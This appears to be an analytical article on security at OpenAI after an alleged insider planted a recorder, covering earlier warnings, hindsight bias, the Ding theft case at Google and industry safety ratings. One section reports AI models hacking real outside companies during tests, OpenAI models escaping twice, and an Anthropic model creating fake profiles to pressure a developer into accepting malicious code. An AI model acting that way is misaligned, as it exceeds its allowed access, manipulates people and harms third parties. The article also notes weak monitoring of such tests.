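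Narrow access also slows research in ways that are hard to measure. A researcher whose experiment keeps failing may never learn that someone in another tent solved the same problem last month. City AM mentioned friction among OpenAI's staff in its coverage of the 2025 controls. Researchers who dislike such rules can also leave for a competitor and take what they know with them.

Stricter hiring cannot easily replace restrictions on access. The Star's reprint points out that federal and California law forbid OpenAI to refuse to hire people because of their nationality, and Knight did not want to do so. "We need the best and brightest minds working on this technology," he said, though he acknowledged the risks. The company can still vet individuals, but vetting can miss someone who becomes disloyal after joining.

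Secrecy can also hide problems from the colleagues who would have noticed them, because someone has to decide who needs to know about a project before anyone knows what will go wrong with it. The two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring could do so because they knew how OpenAI was testing its models, which they might not have known at a company with stricter access rules. In July 2026, the leaders handling the crash of the download service didn't know about the message board that other staff had found in June. No access rule is known to have caused that gap in their knowledge, but tents would make such gaps more likely.

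Security work needs broad access to code. OpenAI argues that defenders have an advantage over attackers because they can let AI agents read all their code. An agent that can follow a flaw from one project into another will find more than an agent confined to a single folder, so the monorepo that worried employees also helps the people trying to protect it. The same broad access makes the agent's account well worth stealing, as Hacktron's use of an employee's Codex showed.

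## Why former employees were not surprised

The former employees who were not surprised by the recorder may have had specific weaknesses at OpenAI in mind, or only a general sense that something would go wrong. If earlier warnings predicted this kind of incident, managers failed to deal with a danger they had heard about. If the warnings were about something else, the former employees' reaction is mostly evidence of their low opinion of OpenAI's security.

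### How closely the warnings match the case

| Feature of the case, as alleged | Closest earlier warning | How close |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted insider | Saunders, September 2024: hundreds of engineers could have got around access controls and stolen models | Close, though he was worried about models, not conversations |
| Entry to a restricted room | Aschenbrenner, June 2024: AI researchers should work in rooms secured against eavesdropping | Loose; he was writing about research across the industry |
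| Internal information found through a staff search tool | Employees' complaints to leaders, reported in November 2026: too many staff could see too much | Close on broad access; the complaints were about code and research notes |
| Possible foreign interest | Aschenbrenner's memo to the board: foreign actors could steal secrets | Close in general; he was mainly worried about China |
| Time to detection (about two days, by OpenAI's estimate) | Two employees' e-mails, 2026: OpenAI was not properly monitoring models during tests | Weak; they were about software, and OpenAI found the recorder itself |

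Saunders's warning fits this case well because it concerned engineers who already worked at OpenAI. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Alfozan had worked there since July 2025, the month the Financial Times reported stricter vetting of the company's staff. If the allegations are true, the vetting did not stop him, though he may have made his plans only after he applied.

The allegation about the search tool is the other one that fits the employees' complaints about broad access well. According to AsiaOne, a court filing alleges that Alfozan used the tool to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. The complaints, as Reuters reported them, do not mention the tool, but such a tool makes broad access more dangerous because an employee no longer has to know which folder to open.

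The warnings fit the reports much less well on physical access, because Reuters's sources and Saunders were talking about code, documents and models. Aschenbrenner came closer in *Situational Awareness*, where he complained that people could simply look through AI companies' office windows. He wanted researchers to work in SCIFs, the US government's term for rooms or buildings designed to keep outsiders from listening in. A company that followed this advice would probably have checked its most sensitive meeting rooms for microphones. But he did not single out OpenAI's conference rooms, and there may be other public warnings about offices that attracted less attention. OpenAI had evidently considered how to control entry, since it had installed fingerprint scanners by July 2025.

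The foreign connection matches the earlier warnings only loosely. Aschenbrenner and the employees alarmed by the 2023 forum hack were worried mainly about China, whereas Alfozan's alleged contacts were Saudi.

OpenAI's own staff found the recorder, although some earlier recording may have gone unnoticed. This counts partly against the critics, because someone with a low opinion of the company's security would have expected it to learn of an intrusion late or from outsiders.

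Most of these warnings were also broad. A warning that a foreign power could get OpenAI's secrets through an employee would have applied equally to an engineer who copied files onto a memory stick and one who hid a microphone. Broad warnings are useful to a company because it has to guard against both. But they are more likely to come true than specific ones, so the people who gave them deserve less credit for foresight.

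### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and much of the research on it goes back to experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975.

Fischhoff gave students a short account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students then estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. Fischhoff did not tell one group how the war had ended. He gave each of four other groups a different outcome as the true one.

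Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those who believed that the British had won gave it about 57%. The effect did not depend on the outcome being true. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave a Gurkha victory a probability of about 38%, compared with about 21% among those who did not know the outcome.

In another experiment, Fischhoff asked students who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave it too high a probability, so they apparently could not set the knowledge aside. He and Ruth Beyth also tested people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated how likely various events were. Afterwards, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

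The Nixon study is the closest to the former employees' situation. By the time Reuters reported their reaction, they knew that someone had hidden a recorder in the conference room. They may sincerely remember having expected something of the kind, even if in 2024 they would have called it unlikely. But Fischhoff's students started at 34%, and hindsight raised that to 57%. The bias can exaggerate a real expectation, and several former employees had clearly been worried about theft for years.

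Statements made before the discovery could not have been influenced by it. Saunders testified two years before anyone found the recorder, and his written testimony has not changed since. The e-mails that The Straits Times described also came before the failure they warned about, though that failure involved models. Employees made the complaints in the Reuters article years ago, but the public learned of them only after the discovery, from people whose memories it could have affected. A 2022 complaint about "security" may have become more pointed in the retelling.

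Hindsight can also make OpenAI look worse than it deserves. Fischhoff found that knowing the outcome changed which details in the account students considered relevant. A product engineer's questions about where executives meet look alarming now, but readers who think the security team should have noticed them in August 2026 are using information the team did not have.

### Who gets quoted

Reuters was writing about warnings inside OpenAI, so it needed sources who had given those warnings or knew about them, and they were the former employees least likely to be surprised. Someone who left with no worries about security and was surprised by the news had little reason to call a reporter and would have added little to the article.

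This is a normal way to report a story, and the article's claims about the monorepo do not depend on whether anyone was surprised. But the reaction is not a substitute for a survey. OpenAI has had thousands of employees, and nobody has published how many former employees Reuters asked or how many gave a different answer.

Former employees may also have been judging OpenAI by practices it had since changed. Someone who left in early 2024, for example, never worked under the controls that the Financial Times described in 2025. Current employees would know more about 2026, but they had good reason to avoid reporters, because OpenAI had just dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with outsiders.

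Better evidence would be a survey, taken before 30 September 2026, that asked a random sample of former employees which incidents they thought likely. No such survey is public, and probably no one had a reason to run one.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A former employee could reasonably have expected an insider case without thinking OpenAI was badly run, because the company had so many employees. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of spying on it in any given year, and each decides independently of the others. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real rate.

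In this example, the chance that a particular employee does not spy in a given year is 0.9999. The chance that none of the 5,000 does is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 5,000 times, or about 0.61, so the chance of at least one case that year is about 39%. Over three years, the chance of no case falls to about 0.22 and the chance of at least one rises to about 78%, even though almost every employee is loyal.

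If a better-run company of the same size vetted and supervised its staff well enough to halve the risk per employee, its chance of at least one case would still be about 22% in a year and 53% in three. Over three years, the worse-run company would be only about one and a half times as likely to have a case. So learning that a company has had one spy should make people only slightly more suspicious of how it is run.

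Growth also has a large effect. OpenAI had a little over 1,000 employees in the spring of 2024. At the original rate, a company of that size would have about a 10% chance of a case in a year, roughly a quarter of the chance at 5,000 employees with the same security.

The invented rate may well be too high. Google's parent company has more than 100,000 employees, so at 1 in 10,000 it should have more than ten spies a year, and the public hears of far fewer. Either most spies are never caught, or the rate is lower. At 1 in 100,000, the company with 5,000 employees would have about a 5% chance of a case in one year and a 14% chance over three years. An employee could still be unsurprised by something with a 14% chance, but could hardly claim to have predicted it.

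The calculation also covers only whether anyone spies. A careful company can limit what a spy gets and notice the spying sooner, and how well it does both is a better measure of its security than whether it ever hires a spy.

### The theft at Google

The best-documented insider case at another AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced his indictment in March 2024, alleges that he copied material from confidential Google files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account. It alleges that he did this from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. Google's system for detecting data theft apparently missed the uploads.

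The files were about the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large AI models. Ding's job gave him access to them. While he was copying them, a young Chinese technology company offered him the post of chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in China and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, while still at Google, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

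Google had trouble with physical access too. The indictment alleges that in December 2023 Ding let a colleague scan his badge at the entrance to a Google building, to make it seem he was at work in the United States while he was in China. This differs from letting someone into a restricted room, but in both cases the company's access records would have been little use unless someone checked them.

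In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the trade-secret convictions. In the ruling, he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

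On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000. By October Ding was appealing, and the State Department had sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported.

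Chhabria also set Alfozan's trial date. The Ding ruling suggests that prosecutors would need more than Alfozan's ties to a foreign venture to sustain an economic espionage charge, and they left open the question of his motive in their October memo.

"Feeble" is the most troubling word in the ruling for anyone asking whether OpenAI is unusual. A disorganised thief took confidential files from Google for almost a year, even though Google had been defending itself against foreign hackers since long before OpenAI existed. Compared with that, finding a recorder after two days is respectable. But the comparison makes OpenAI look a little better than it should, because a circuit board behind a television is easier to find by chance than a file transfer.

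Two cases, Ding's and Alfozan's, are too few to show which company has the bigger problem. Google has many more employees, and either company may have had other thieves nobody caught.

### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had hacked outside companies during tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all three involved the same mistake by Irregular, a contractor that had misconfigured the tests. The mistake also affected Meta, where a model meant to attack a fictitious company broke into a real one that used the same name on its website. Irregular said it had resolved the problems and was working on new standards for such tests.

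Staff at Anthropic, like staff at OpenAI, did not notice at first. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, told the paper that the companies "don't monitor what's happening" in these tests. The two employees who e-mailed OpenAI's executives had made much the same complaint, so this weakness was probably common in the industry.

OpenAI's failure still looks worse than its rivals' because its models escaped on their own twice. Anthropic also stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems after its disclosure, whereas OpenAI had resumed its tests after the first escape.

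The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models from several companies, described a case in which one of Anthropic's models created online profiles and used them to pressure a human software developer to accept malicious code. The developer did not accept it. This happened in the institute's own test, so it reflects on the model more than on how well Anthropic guards its secrets.

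None of these incidents involved a disloyal employee. They make OpenAI look less unusual in how it monitors tests, but they don't help compare how well companies protect meeting rooms or research notes.

### Independent ratings

An independent rating of AI companies' security could settle the matter. The best-known recent rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The institute collected public documents and sent the companies a survey, which OpenAI and four others answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

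OpenAI came second in the index with a C, down from a C+ the winter before. The index grades companies on safety, and the institute says it cannot assess what they invest in cybersecurity to protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. A company's grade therefore does not show how well it protects its secrets. The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, the Hacktron test and the recorder.

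An older scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025), came closer to measuring security. It was current to July 2025 and gave 12% of its total weight to a category called "Prep for extreme security". OpenAI scored zero in that category, but the highest score of any company was only 5%.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (A+ = 4.3) | AI Lab Watch, July 2025: overall | AI Lab Watch: preparation for extreme security |
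|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 27% | 3% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 17% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 21% | 5% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 5% | 0% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Not rated | Not rated |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | Not rated | Not rated |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 1% | 0% |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not rated | Not rated |
| Microsoft | Not rated | 3% | 0% |

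The gap between 0% and 5% is too small to show that OpenAI was much worse than Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Judging by the category's name, the scorecard measured whether companies were ready for the most capable attackers, and none met its standard. The scorecard is also well over a year old and probably could not reflect the tightening that the Financial Times reported that same month.

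One of the seven experts who graded the companies for the index, David Krueger, founded a nonprofit that aims to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. A friendlier panel might have graded every company higher, but their order might not have changed.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the published safety frameworks of twelve companies, which explain how each company will manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. This is a good way to find out what a company has promised, but it can't show whether an engineer can walk into a meeting room.

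The companies' promises still show how much protection they commit to against insiders. Google DeepMind's framework uses a scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND, in which the third level is the first meant to withstand malicious insiders as well as organised criminals. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind recommends a level just above the second for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the third only once models greatly speed up AI research. Its actual defences may be stronger. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an analyst's comparison of four companies, points out that Anthropic's security standard makes an exception for some insiders. So even Anthropic, which got the highest overall score in both ratings, does not promise to stop every disloyal employee.
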